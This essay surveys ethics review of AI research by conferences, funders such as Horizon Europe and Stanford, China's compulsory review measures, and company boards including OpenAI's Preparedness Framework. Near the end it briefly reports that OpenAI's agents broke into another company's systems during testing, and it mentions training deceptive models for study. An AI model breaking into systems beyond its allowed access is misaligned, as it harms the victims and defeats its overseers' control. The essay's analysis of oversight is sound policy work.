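By the time a conference receives a paper, the researchers have already collected the data and built the model. Most of the conditions that NAACL set in 2021 required authors to clarify matters such as how they had treated human subjects and whether they had complied with websites' terms of service. If participants weren't offered a choice, a clarification can't give them one afterward. Rejecting a paper may not keep it from readers either, because NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers online before review.

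Defenders of conference review can reply that researchers know in advance what questions will be on the form. A student who expects a question about IRB approval in the spring has a reason to seek approval in the fall, and a team that has seen the list of withdrawn datasets can choose a different dataset before training. Some students now learn to think this way in class through the University of Washington's *Ethics Review Assignment*, in which they review published papers using the NeurIPS guidelines.

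Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Prompting such reviews could be the most important effect of conference review, because an institution can examine a project before it begins, especially when funding depends on the review, as it does at Stanford. But the claim comes from people who ran the NeurIPS process, and these institutions might have set up reviews anyway.

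Reviewers flagged 25% of datasets papers in 2022 and 11% in 2023. The organizers took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but two committees could barely agree on which papers to flag, so the drop may be due to differences in how reviewers flag papers as much as to changes in what researchers do. A better test would be to give the same ethics reviewers a random sample of papers from several years, without telling them which year each came from.

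### Can companies avoid it?

Many companies submit papers to conferences. Of the 1,898 papers that Ashurst and colleagues examined, 6% had only industry authors and another 32% had authors from both industry and universities. More than 16% had an author from Google, DeepMind or another part of Alphabet. Conferences can get detailed impact analysis from companies. The GPT-3 paper, for example, discussed misuse, bias and energy use in detail, and some of its authors worked mainly on that analysis.

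But OpenAI chose to submit that paper. A company can submit a harmless paper about a training method and say nothing about the model trained with it, or describe the model only in a report on its own website. Conference ethics reviewers also have no say over a product launch, even when the product uses a method they have read about.

Stricter rules would probably bind academics more than companies, because doctoral students need publications to get jobs, while a company with a valuable product can do without them. If NeurIPS required proof of independent review from every author, some companies might submit fewer papers. This is a reason to introduce the requirement gradually, and it suggests that a conference is the wrong body to control the most sensitive commercial research.

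### Can statements be more than boilerplate?

NeurIPS encouraged boilerplate in 2020 by giving authors a sentence to use if they foresaw no consequences for society. Some authors copied it without explaining why it applied. Ashurst and colleagues blamed the incentives, since authors had to include a statement but it did not have to meet any standard. Writing a candid statement took time and might have drawn criticism, and authors faced no penalty for a careless one.

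Encouragingly, three-quarters of theory papers included some kind of impact statement even though their authors could have opted out. Ashurst and colleagues thought it unfair to judge the idea of impact statements on a single year in which authors had so little guidance. The change to a checklist has made it harder to tell whether authors improved, because they can now discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper. That discussion also counts toward the page limit, so it competes with the science for space.

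A useful impact statement can be short. Zhou and colleagues developed a statistical method for auditing AI systems and warned that people might mistake a weak audit for proof that a system is robust. That warning is more useful than a page on privacy in general because it concerns a mistake that users of this method could make. Conferences could ask every author to name a harm this specific and to report anything the team changed because of it. Many teams would report no changes, but the others would supply the evidence of action that the 2020 statements lacked.

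## What do research funders ask of AI projects?

Funders can ask questions earlier than conferences can. Researchers applying for a grant usually haven't trained the model yet, so they can still change the plan, and they have a reason to cooperate because they want the money. The funder loses this leverage when the grant ends. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) called funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage" at Stanford University.

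One of Stanford's AI grant programs withholds money until a panel has discussed each project's possible effects on society. The European Union reviews the ethics of projects on a much larger scale under Horizon Europe, its research funding program for 2021 to 2027. Both consider harms that a US IRB should leave out of its review.

### The EU's questions about AI

Applicants to Horizon Europe start with a table of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as human participants, animals and personal data. AI is a new category in this program. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) lists the AI questions and what applicants must supply if they answer yes.

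| Question | What applicants must supply after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | How people will learn that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are; steps against bias; protection of rights; a plan for reducing risks |
| Could the AI stigmatize people or discriminate against them? | Measures to prevent this |
| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decisions? | How humans will keep meaningful control; how the people affected will learn of the AI's role |
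| Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended use or another plausible one? | Why the project needs this technology; how the team will reduce the risks; in serious cases, an algorithmic or human-rights impact assessment |
| Does it raise other issues, such as deceptive AI or AI that encourages addiction? | How the team will handle them |

For example, three universities that want to build software to help job centers decide which unemployed people get retraining would probably answer yes to the first four questions. They would have to explain how a caseworker could overrule the software and how an unemployed person would find out that it had influenced the decision. Their risk assessment would also have to cover the software's use after launch.

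Under the guide, AI systems should also not "create attachment or stimulate addiction". A team seeking EU money to make a chatbot warmer would have to address this rule, but a company paying for its own test would not.

The guide dates from July 2021, before ChatGPT, but *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) still directed applicants to it in March 2026. The guide's questions suit software with a known purpose, like the job-center tool. None of its AI questions covers what a general-purpose model might turn out to be able to do. Applicants who cannot yet identify the risks may instead describe how they will look for them. This rule is sensible for such research, but its value depends heavily on how good the search is.

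Work that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon goes to a separate security screening, according to Fernandez-Ranada. The ethics experts deal with other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance that restricts civil liberties.

### From screening to contract

Scientific reviewers judge the proposal first. If it involves AI, they also assess its technical robustness, including accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack, and ethics experts take that assessment into account, according to slides by Karatzas (2022). Two ethics experts then screen each shortlisted proposal, unless an earlier check found no ethical issues. Proposals that use human embryos or embryonic stem cells skip this screening and go straight to a full assessment.

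The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), a set of training slides on the screening, gives three examples of AI research that may need a full assessment:

- surveillance technology that is unnecessary or disproportionate in a democratic society;
- social scoring or automated psychological profiling that could violate human dignity or lead to discrimination; and
- systems that could do significant harm to society or the environment, through their intended use or a plausible alternative.

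Experts can also refer a project for a full assessment because of its scale, because the applicants seem unaware of major ethical issues, or because nobody can find an adequate way to limit misuse. Other reasons include intrusive profiling and deception that may harm participants. The Reddit experiment involved both, so an application to fund it should have gone to a full assessment. The job-center software might avoid one if the experts thought its problems were only moderately serious and the universities had addressed them well.

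At least four outside experts carry out the full assessment. They can clear the project, set conditions or ask for more information. They can refuse it only after a second assessment, which, according to Fernandez-Ranada, is reserved for exceptional cases where the experts cannot draw up a suitable list of conditions. The EU cannot finance a proposal that fails this second assessment, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

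The applicants' self-assessment then becomes part of the grant agreement, along with any conditions the experts have set. If the universities promised to test their software for bias against older workers, the EU could later check whether they had done so. A project officer can carry out an ethics check with one or more experts, while a panel of five outside experts conducts the more thorough ethics review. The EU can order either one if the researchers start something unexpected, and it can also audit a project.

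The EU can require researchers to appoint an independent ethics adviser who reports to the funder. If the researchers propose an adviser themselves, the European Commission's *Roles and Functions of Ethics Advisors/Ethics Advisory Boards in EC-funded Projects* recommends written reports but doesn't require them.

### How many projects the experts flag

The most detailed figures come from Horizon 2020, the previous program, which had no separate category for AI. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, studied 8,482 shortlisted proposals, some for training grants and others for the European Research Council (ERC), which funds research in every field. Ethics experts gave 58% of the proposals only conditional clearance, and in those they identified more than twice as many ethical issues as the applicants had. In the physical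 sciences and engineering, the group that included information science, they identified more than three times as many.

These figures suggest that researchers often overlook ethical issues in their own projects, though the experts can also be wrong. The gaps were widest for work outside the EU and for environment, health and safety, where some of the extra issues the experts found may have been about paperwork. Pina also worked for a Commission agency that manages research grants.

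Refusals on ethical grounds were very rare. More than 99% of the conditions on training grants were due after researchers signed the grant agreement, compared with 26% on ERC grants. The ERC therefore made better use of its leverage, though it presumably created more work for researchers before they could start. Half of the ERC projects cleared with conditions had eight or more.

Screening only the shortlist keeps the number of reviews manageable. Horizon Europe received 148,884 eligible proposals from 2021 to 2025 and had selected 21,329 for funding by January 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes report on Research and Technological Development Activities in 2025* (2026). Having two experts screen each selected proposal would take about 43,000 reviews, compared with nearly 300,000 if they screened every eligible proposal.

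The Commission has proposed €175 billion for the next program, which would run from 2028 to 2034, according to the European Research Council's *Annual Report on the ERC activities and achievements in 2025* (2026). The proposal, which is still under negotiation, would double the ERC's budget. If the ethics procedure stays the same, the experts will probably have many more projects to read. The ERC's peer reviewers are already under strain, and the council has changed its procedures to reduce their workload.

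### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A Stanford institute that funds AI research chooses the proposals it wants to support, then sends them to the Ethics and Society Review, a panel of professors from departments such as computer science, medicine and philosophy. The institute releases the money only after the panel finishes its review. The panel can recommend against funding a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

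Each application includes a statement of at least a page on the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely, so the panel began asking applicants to state a general principle for reducing each risk and show how they had applied it in their design. Two panelists read each proposal, one from outside its field. If the panelists have concerns, they ask the researchers to respond, and the discussion can go through several rounds.

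In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects for a response. Three of those ten went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the concerns in the seed proposals. The panel's figures include only concerns that the researchers had not already raised.

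| Concern | Raised by researchers | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Too few perspectives in design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful use of the technology by others | 10 | 8 |
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |

The panel added at least one concern to 26 of the 35 proposals, which supports the EU finding that outsiders notice things applicants miss. But both the panel and the applicants kept raising matters that an IRB would handle, which shows some confusion about the panel's job.

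One of the large projects was a plan to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to engage and neglect poorer students who were more likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity.

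The panel accepted a weaker answer from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work. The team explained how it would protect data during the research, but not what would protect workers once a company sold the sensors. The panel recommended the project after the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. Those explanations might influence other researchers, but they would do little to stop an employer who wanted to monitor staff.

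### What the researchers thought

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to submit future projects to the panel, though some only if they had to, and 58% said the process had influenced their project's design. In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, but another six expected the process to shape their work later. One of the four was considering making privacy the main subject of the research. Another interviewee said the panel's questions concerned data the team had already collected, so even review at the funding stage can come too late.

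The survey doesn't show how researchers who are reluctant would respond to the ethics process. A few participants had applied to this grant program partly because of that process, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. The people who designed the process also wrote the evaluation, although they brought in others to conduct the interviews.

Researchers most often asked for more guidance. Some wanted the panel to tell them how serious a risk was as well as point it out. One engineer called the last round of replies "busy work" that was never going to change the research.

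In the survey, 20 of 26 respondents agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be able to reject proposals. Interviewees were more doubtful, especially engineers, who worried that fear of possible harms would keep people from studying important questions. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB gets into trouble if it approves too many harmful experiments, whereas this panel would face no such consequences. The panelists also disagreed, and at least one wanted to veto several projects, so the approval of all 41 partly reflects the panel's preference for persuasion.

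Bernstein and colleagues hoped to extend the process to fields such as bioengineering and share their materials with other universities. They recognized that 400 proposals a year would overwhelm the professors, and suggested that staff or junior researchers could first filter out about half as low-risk.

### Harm to participants or harm to society?

Other public funders vary in whether they look beyond the people taking part in a study. Canadian federal funders require ethics approval before they release money, but not when researchers apply, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Ethics and integrity*. The US National Science Foundation follows the Common Rule, so IRB review of its projects is limited to risks to participants. It also judges proposals on their "broader impacts", but this criterion is about benefits to society. UK Research and Innovation is closer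 to the EU, because it commonly asks about responsible innovation as well as ethics in its application forms, which gives applicants a reason to discuss harm to society.

Private funders of AI safety research can set their own conditions. A grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest of these funders, does not by itself bring a project under the Common Rule. A grantee might train a model to be deceptive in order to study it, and a review that considered only risks to participants would miss any danger to bystanders.

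### Private money and changing plans

Companies that want public money have to answer the funder's questions. Small companies that apply to Eurostars, for example, complete an ethics self-assessment that the funder may later check, according to Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2025). But a company that pays for its own frontier model does not face these questions, because it does not need to apply for funding.

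Bernstein and colleagues argued that their panel did not threaten academic freedom because researchers could still get money elsewhere. This defense is reasonable, but it also means that researchers with other funding can avoid the panel. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that companies could create similar leverage internally by linking review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff. This could give a company's ethics committee some influence over its researchers, but not over the executives who control hiring.

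Funders also have trouble with projects that change after the award. Suppose that, in its second year, the job-center team replaces a simple scoring formula with a chatbot that interviews unemployed people. The chatbot might draw out private information or mislead people about who was making the decision. According to the University of Ljubljana, EU rules require the researchers to tell the funder about substantial new ethical issues and, where necessary, get updated approvals. But the researchers first have to notice the issues, and in the Horizon 2020 study applicants identified fewer than half as many as the experts did, even with a checklist. An independent adviser might notice more, but the experts required one for only 9% of the conditionally cleared proposals in that study.

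Stanford planned to use researchers' annual grant reports to ask about changes. Another EU-funded project has developed methods for repeated ethics review and for placing an ethics adviser inside a research team, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The project has tried these methods in workshops with ethics committee members in four cities, a much easier test than a real project with deadlines.

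These methods work only while the grant lasts. The job-center team's risk plan has to cover the software's use after launch, but a company that later buys the software will not have signed the grant agreement.

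## What does China's compulsory ethics review of AI require?

China has made ethics review compulsory for some AI work, including work that companies fund themselves. Since December 2023, universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies have needed a committee's approval for projects that raise certain ethical risks. The committee can refuse a project or stop it later. Further rules that apply only to AI took effect in March 2026.

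### Who needs a committee

The general rules are the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which ten national bodies issued together in September 2023. According to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation from a research center at Georgetown University, they cover three main kinds of work:

- research on human participants, including research that uses personal information;
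- research on laboratory animals; and
- other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

The US rules don't cover the woman who wrote about her divorce on a public blog, but China's could. Training a model on her post uses her personal information, and the Measures make no exception for publicly available information. They cover technology development as well as research, so they can apply even if the developer isn't seeking generalizable knowledge.

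An organization working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up its own ethics review committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the Measures don't define. Other organizations can choose whether to have one. An organization without an adequate committee must commission another committee for any project that needs review.

A committee has at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in ethics or law, people of different genders and people from other organizations. No member has to represent the public or the people whom the research may affect. The organization provides the committee's staff, offices and money, and must ensure that the committee works independently. That may be difficult when members review their own colleagues' work.

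The project's leader submits a plan that sets out the risks, safeguards, funding and conflicts of interest. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. They consider whether the project has social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. For algorithms, they also consider fairness, transparency, reliability and human control. If the project's risk is no greater than that of daily life, two members can approve it without a meeting, but they cannot refuse it.

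### The second review by outside experts

Some projects also need approval from experts outside the organization. The 2023 list of these projects had seven entries, including the creation of new species and trials of brain implants. Three entries concern AI:

- "human-computer fusion systems that have a strong impact on human subjective behavior", emotions or health;
- models and applications with "the ability to mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness"; and
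- "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy", where there are risks to safety or health.

A program that set patients' drug doses without a doctor would probably count as a highly autonomous system. What counts as human-computer fusion is less clear. It comes right after brain implants on the list, which suggests a device joined to the body, but a companion chatbot might also qualify because it can strongly affect someone's emotions. The entry on public opinion may be the broadest, because a general chatbot that millions of people ask about politics could influence what they think.

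A provincial authority or national ministry appoints at least five experts, none of them from the committee that approved the project. They check whether that committee followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably, and two-thirds of them must agree on the result. They must also consider the "actual situation" of China's scientific development, which gives them some room to approve risky work that the country wants. The original committee then makes its decision based on their opinion.

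The list doesn't mention models that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Such a model could still need ordinary review because of the danger to life and health. The outside experts might also review it, but because it could influence public opinion rather than because of these capabilities. The authorities can add entries to the list as the technology changes.

### What the AI measures add

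The industry ministry published draft rules for AI in August 2025. It and nine other departments issued a revised version on March 20, 2026, which took effect that day, according to the Chinese text in 中国科学院物理研究所's *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on April 3. These are trial rules too, and the 2023 Measures apply to anything they don't cover. The new rules apply to work done in mainland China, so a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore wouldn't be covered.

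The AI measures give reviewers more detailed questions, grouped under human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), reviewers check how developers chose their training data, whether users can intervene in the system and whether someone could trace a fault through its logs. They also look for safeguards against "algorithmic exploitation", which Geopolitechs links to the treatment of ride-hailing and food-delivery workers.

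The main new institution is the service center, which local or national authorities can set up to review projects for organizations that lack a capable committee. A center can also do second reviews, but not of a project it has already reviewed. Centers should help small companies, and their staff may find it easier than a company's own employees to refuse a project. But if centers depend on fees from the companies that commission them, they could face the same pressure to approve projects that commercial ethics boards face in the US.

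The final text is stricter than the draft about committees. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services (Draft for Public Feedback)* (2026) shows that the draft required committees only of organizations "with the necessary prerequisites", which might have excused a company that had not spent money on one. The final text returns to the 2023 test of whether the research is sensitive. Geopolitechs overstates the rule when it reports that every organization developing AI must have a committee.

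The final text is weaker than the draft on misuse. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final version mentions only its expected application. The developer of a voice-copying tool could therefore write about audiobooks and leave out fraud. A careful reviewer could still ask about fraud, but the EU's form requires grant applicants to consider other plausible uses from the start.

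### How long approval takes

The rules set these limits for AI projects:

| Step | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| First review | 30 days after the committee accepts the application |
| Appeal | 3 working days to file, then 7 working days for a new decision if the grounds are good |
| Second review by outside experts | 30 days after they receive the application |
| Emergency review | 72 hours, or 36 hours for the stage before a second review |
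| Follow-up after approval | Every 12 months, or every 6 for listed projects |
| Registration of a new committee | 30 days |
| Registration of an approved listed project | 30 days |
| Annual report to the government | March 31 |

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to make its companion chatbot warmer, and its committee decides that the project is on the list. The two reviews could take about two months, or longer if the committee needs more information. The company would then have to report any change in the ethical risks, and the committee would normally review the project again within six months. This process is slow for a company that changes its product every week, but two committee members can approve small changes to an approved plan if they don't worsen the balance of risks and benefits.

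The company might be able to skip the second review, which is not required when ethical compliance is already a condition of another government procedure, such as registering an algorithm. 工业和信息化部's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's explanation of the measures, presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

The exemption could remove many chatbots from the experts' workload. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview, explains that providers of recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content must already register their algorithms if their services can influence public opinion or mobilize society. The ethics list uses almost the same test. However, the company would still need its own committee's approval, and registration would replace the second review only if it covered ethics. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit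 proof of ethics review when they register, but the measures contain no such requirement.

### What happens to violators

Organizations break the rules if they start a project without the required approval, go beyond what the committee approved, or obtain approval with forged documents. Committee members break them if they help with the forgery or abuse their position. The 2023 Measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws. The AI measures name several of these laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, whereas the draft named only the law on scientific progress.

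Anyone may report a violation to the organization or the authorities. The organization is mainly responsible for investigating misconduct by its own staff, but a higher authority takes over if the organization or its leaders are suspected. This saves the government work, but it depends on companies being willing to look for violations in projects they may want to finish.

### Evidence from practice

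There is much less evidence about how the reviews work in practice than about what the rules require. Organizations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, so the government should know how many committees exist and what they approve. But the 2023 Measures require committees to publish their procedures but not their decisions. The industry ministry's explanation in April 2026 gave no figures for committees, refusals or penalties under the earlier rules.

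The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) acknowledged that companies lacked technical methods, complete standards and tools for managing ethical risks. This was more than two years after the 2023 Measures took effect, so some committees had presumably been reviewing AI projects with little guidance.

In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot program in provinces that already have national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes plans to establish specialist review bodies, write more than five standards and build a database of cases involving ethical risk. These are still only plans, but the database could be especially useful if it includes projects that committees refused or changed, since new committees could learn from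 them.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which helped issue the 2023 Measures, unveiled an academic ethics review committee in July 2026 (王, 2026, *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌*). 王 doesn't connect the committee with the Measures, and the unveiling is little evidence of how the committee will treat difficult applications.

Regulators have taken action against AI companies, but mostly for other reasons. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, found that penalties mainly concerned content safety and failures to register. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of AI companion apps whose characters had produced vulgar material. The regulator acted on what the characters had already said to users, whereas a prospective review might have examined how they would behave.

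Chinese scholars have questioned whether ethics committees are capable enough. 张 (2026) interviewed experts on AI in medicine for *AI与伦理*, an article in a science newspaper. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University said that committees' abilities varied widely and that those without the right specialists should bring in independent advisers. He also warned that researchers had to follow the approved plan in practice, not just on paper. His criticism concerned medical committees, which have had more time to gain experience than most committees at AI companies.

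Another interviewee, the historian of medicine Zhang Daqing, said that older people and others with little access to digital technology were excluded from making the rules for medical AI and holding it to account. The 2023 Measures contain no provision for including them on committees. The Measures could require each committee to have at least one member from a group that its projects often affect, such as patients or delivery workers.

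### Protecting people or controlling opinion?

Much of the Chinese system protects people in ways a US or European committee would recognize. Reviewers check consent, privacy and discrimination, and outside experts examine autonomous systems that could injure someone. The entry on public opinion can also protect people. A Chinese committee could have stopped the covert Reddit experiment, on which the Zurich committee could only give advice.

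But the rules can also be read as a way for the state to control opinion. They list risks to "public order" alongside risks to life and health as reasons for review. The preface to CSET's translation of the draft says the committees' job is partly to ensure that AI does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". This is the translators' interpretation, as neither set of review criteria mentions the Party. However, 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), the official notice of the 2023 Measures, records that a central Party commission on science and technology agreed to the Measures.

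Suppose one team builds bots that spread false rumors about a bank, and another builds an app that helps delivery drivers organize complaints about their pay. Both systems could mobilize public opinion, so both could need the second review, by experts the government chooses. An expert who wanted to protect people from manipulation would object to the bots but probably not to the app, while one who wanted to prevent unrest might object to both.

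The rules require developers to get approval for systems that can influence opinion but don't ban such systems, so one that spreads official messages could presumably pass even if it manipulated people. A rule designed only to protect the public would focus on deception and apply equally to the government's own systems. Publishing refusals and the reasons for them, without trade secrets, would make it easier to see whether reviewers were protecting the bank's customers, the drivers or the authorities.

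## How do AI companies review their own research and launches?

A Chinese company that does ethically sensitive AI research must have a review committee. Most companies elsewhere can decide whether to have one and what it can do. Several large developers have set up committees anyway. Reviewers inside a company can see a project months before it reaches a conference or a regulator, when it is still easy to change, but they work for the organization that wants to launch it.

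### A project's path through Microsoft

Suppose a bank asks Microsoft for an AI system that will decide which borrowers get more time to repay their loans. Under Microsoft's internal rules, the product team starts with an impact assessment, a form that sets out what the system is for, whom it will affect and how it could go wrong. The team also checks whether the project is a "sensitive use", meaning that it could:

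- affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, such as access to credit or work;
- injure someone physically or psychologically; or
- restrict someone's human rights.

The bank's system meets the first test, so the team must report it to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Staff there sort the cases and bring in specialists for the difficult ones. For this system, they might ask a lawyer about lending rules and a researcher about whether the system would treat some neighborhoods worse than others. A new or especially serious problem can go to senior executives. The review may result in conditions, such as requiring a bank employee to confirm every refusal.

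If the product team dislikes the committee's decision, it can appeal to a more senior executive, who may also be responsible for sales. Unlike an IRB, a committee of employees usually can't enforce a refusal if the chief executive disagrees. The borrowers can't appeal, because they are unlikely to know the review took place.

Microsoft reported more than 900 submissions to this process between 2019 and 2023, about 300 of them in 2023. This shows that employees use it, but the number of projects that reviewers refused or changed would be a better measure of its effect. Outsiders mostly have to rely on examples of those decisions. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft expected the software to make more mistakes with women and minorities, which would lead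 police to question innocent people. It agreed to supply the technology to a prison, where it thought the use would be more contained.

Microsoft also sells its voice-copying service only to approved customers and requires the speaker to take part in making the copy. These examples show that Microsoft will give up some sales on ethical grounds, but not whether its reviewers could stop a product that the company's growth depended on.

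### Google DeepMind's committees

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that recommends whether work on a model should continue and on what conditions. A separate council focuses on extreme risks from future systems that might do most intellectual tasks as well as people.

DeepMind's best-known published example of a review is that of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. At the time, the company's review committee met every two weeks to consider projects, papers and collaborations. Before releasing AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in subjects including biology, security and ethics. It then made the predictions freely available.

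This review considered possible harm to bystanders, but it reached the decision that most of the scientists involved presumably wanted, and DeepMind chose both the experts and which case to publicize. A case in which the committee stopped a project would be better evidence of its power, but a company has little reason to publicize one.

### Two outside boards that failed

In March 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI. Employees objected to the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

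Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept an outside ethics board for about three years. In June 2022, the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon put the plan on hold. The resignations had more influence than the members' advice, but they also ended those members' oversight of the company.

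### What makes an ethics board independent?

A company that wants a longer-lasting board has to make five main choices.

| Choice | Options | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Advise leaders, oversee projects, interpret the company's principles, guard against extreme risks or choose directors | An adviser needs leaders who will listen, but a board that chooses directors can replace them |
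| Legal form | A committee of employees, a separate organization under contract or a trust that owns special shares | Management can close an internal committee more easily than an outside body |
| Members | The directors, a selection committee or existing members appoint new ones | Members can refuse more safely if they have fixed terms and the company can't remove them over a decision |
| Decision rule | The size of the majority, who can call a meeting and whether decisions are binding | A board that meets only at the company's request may miss an emergency |
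| Resources | Money, time, information and access to outside experts | A company has less leverage if it pays several years in advance |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board outside the company to decide whether particular posts should stay up. Meta funds a trust several years ahead, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. A contract binds Meta to the board's decisions. This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because courts often make a company that breaks a contract pay compensation rather than keep its promise.

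Powers that come with shares are usually easier to enforce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. The trust cannot directly veto a model, but it helps choose the directors who can replace the chief executive.

Outside reviewers are more independent than internal committees, but they often have less information. An employee may hear about a risky project from a colleague, while an outsider depends on what the company provides. The company can leave out an awkward result or bury it in a long document. Outsiders who worked full-time might find more, but qualified people usually have other jobs. Members of internal committees are less independent because the managers they might annoy also control their jobs. In 2022, for example,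 Twitter dismissed most of its team working on ethical AI.

A single outside board could gain more expertise and independence by serving several companies. Its members would learn what a well-run review looks like, and the board could survive losing one client. But companies would have to trust it not to pass secrets to their rivals.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides safety review among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. This group studies the risk most closely, but OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

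OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the framework's two thresholds. A model that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm reaches "High" and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that could create new ways of causing such harm reaches "Critical" and also needs safeguards during development. The Critical threshold matters more for prospective review because it can stop work that the public would never see.

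The board committee has the strongest formal power. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would become independent and be able to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to the Dutch news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* from Tweakers. The full board would also get regular briefings, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. There seems to be no public account of the committee delaying a model.

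OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. An IRB has no such provision, and would not accept another hospital's dangerous drug trial as a reason to approve a similar one.

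A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what could undermine that judgment. The record draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts. The framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released, and internal use only in some cases.

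OpenAI's framework also focuses on very large harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A warmer chatbot that contributed to 1,000 extra crises a month, each involving one user, would not obviously qualify. The framework includes large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. The chatbot's effect on lonely users would have to be caught by someone in the company other than the people applying the framework.

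Committees also need staff to do the tests. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders have little way of checking which account is right. In December 2025 OpenAI had announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists, but Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) described it as an advisory group.

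### From training to release

OpenAI described a more detailed process in November 2026, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during testing that summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and release. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

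The review before internal deployment may be the most important, because it comes before the model has much access to the outside world. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, once employees are using a model, they can connect it to the internet, the company's code and its internal messaging system, Slack. A mistake at this point could do serious damage long before a launch committee considers the product.

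It is less clear who must conduct these reviews. OpenAI requires a review at each step, but says decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Read literally, this lets a research team's managers clear a model for internal use without consulting either group. The company may intend a stricter rule than its wording suggests.

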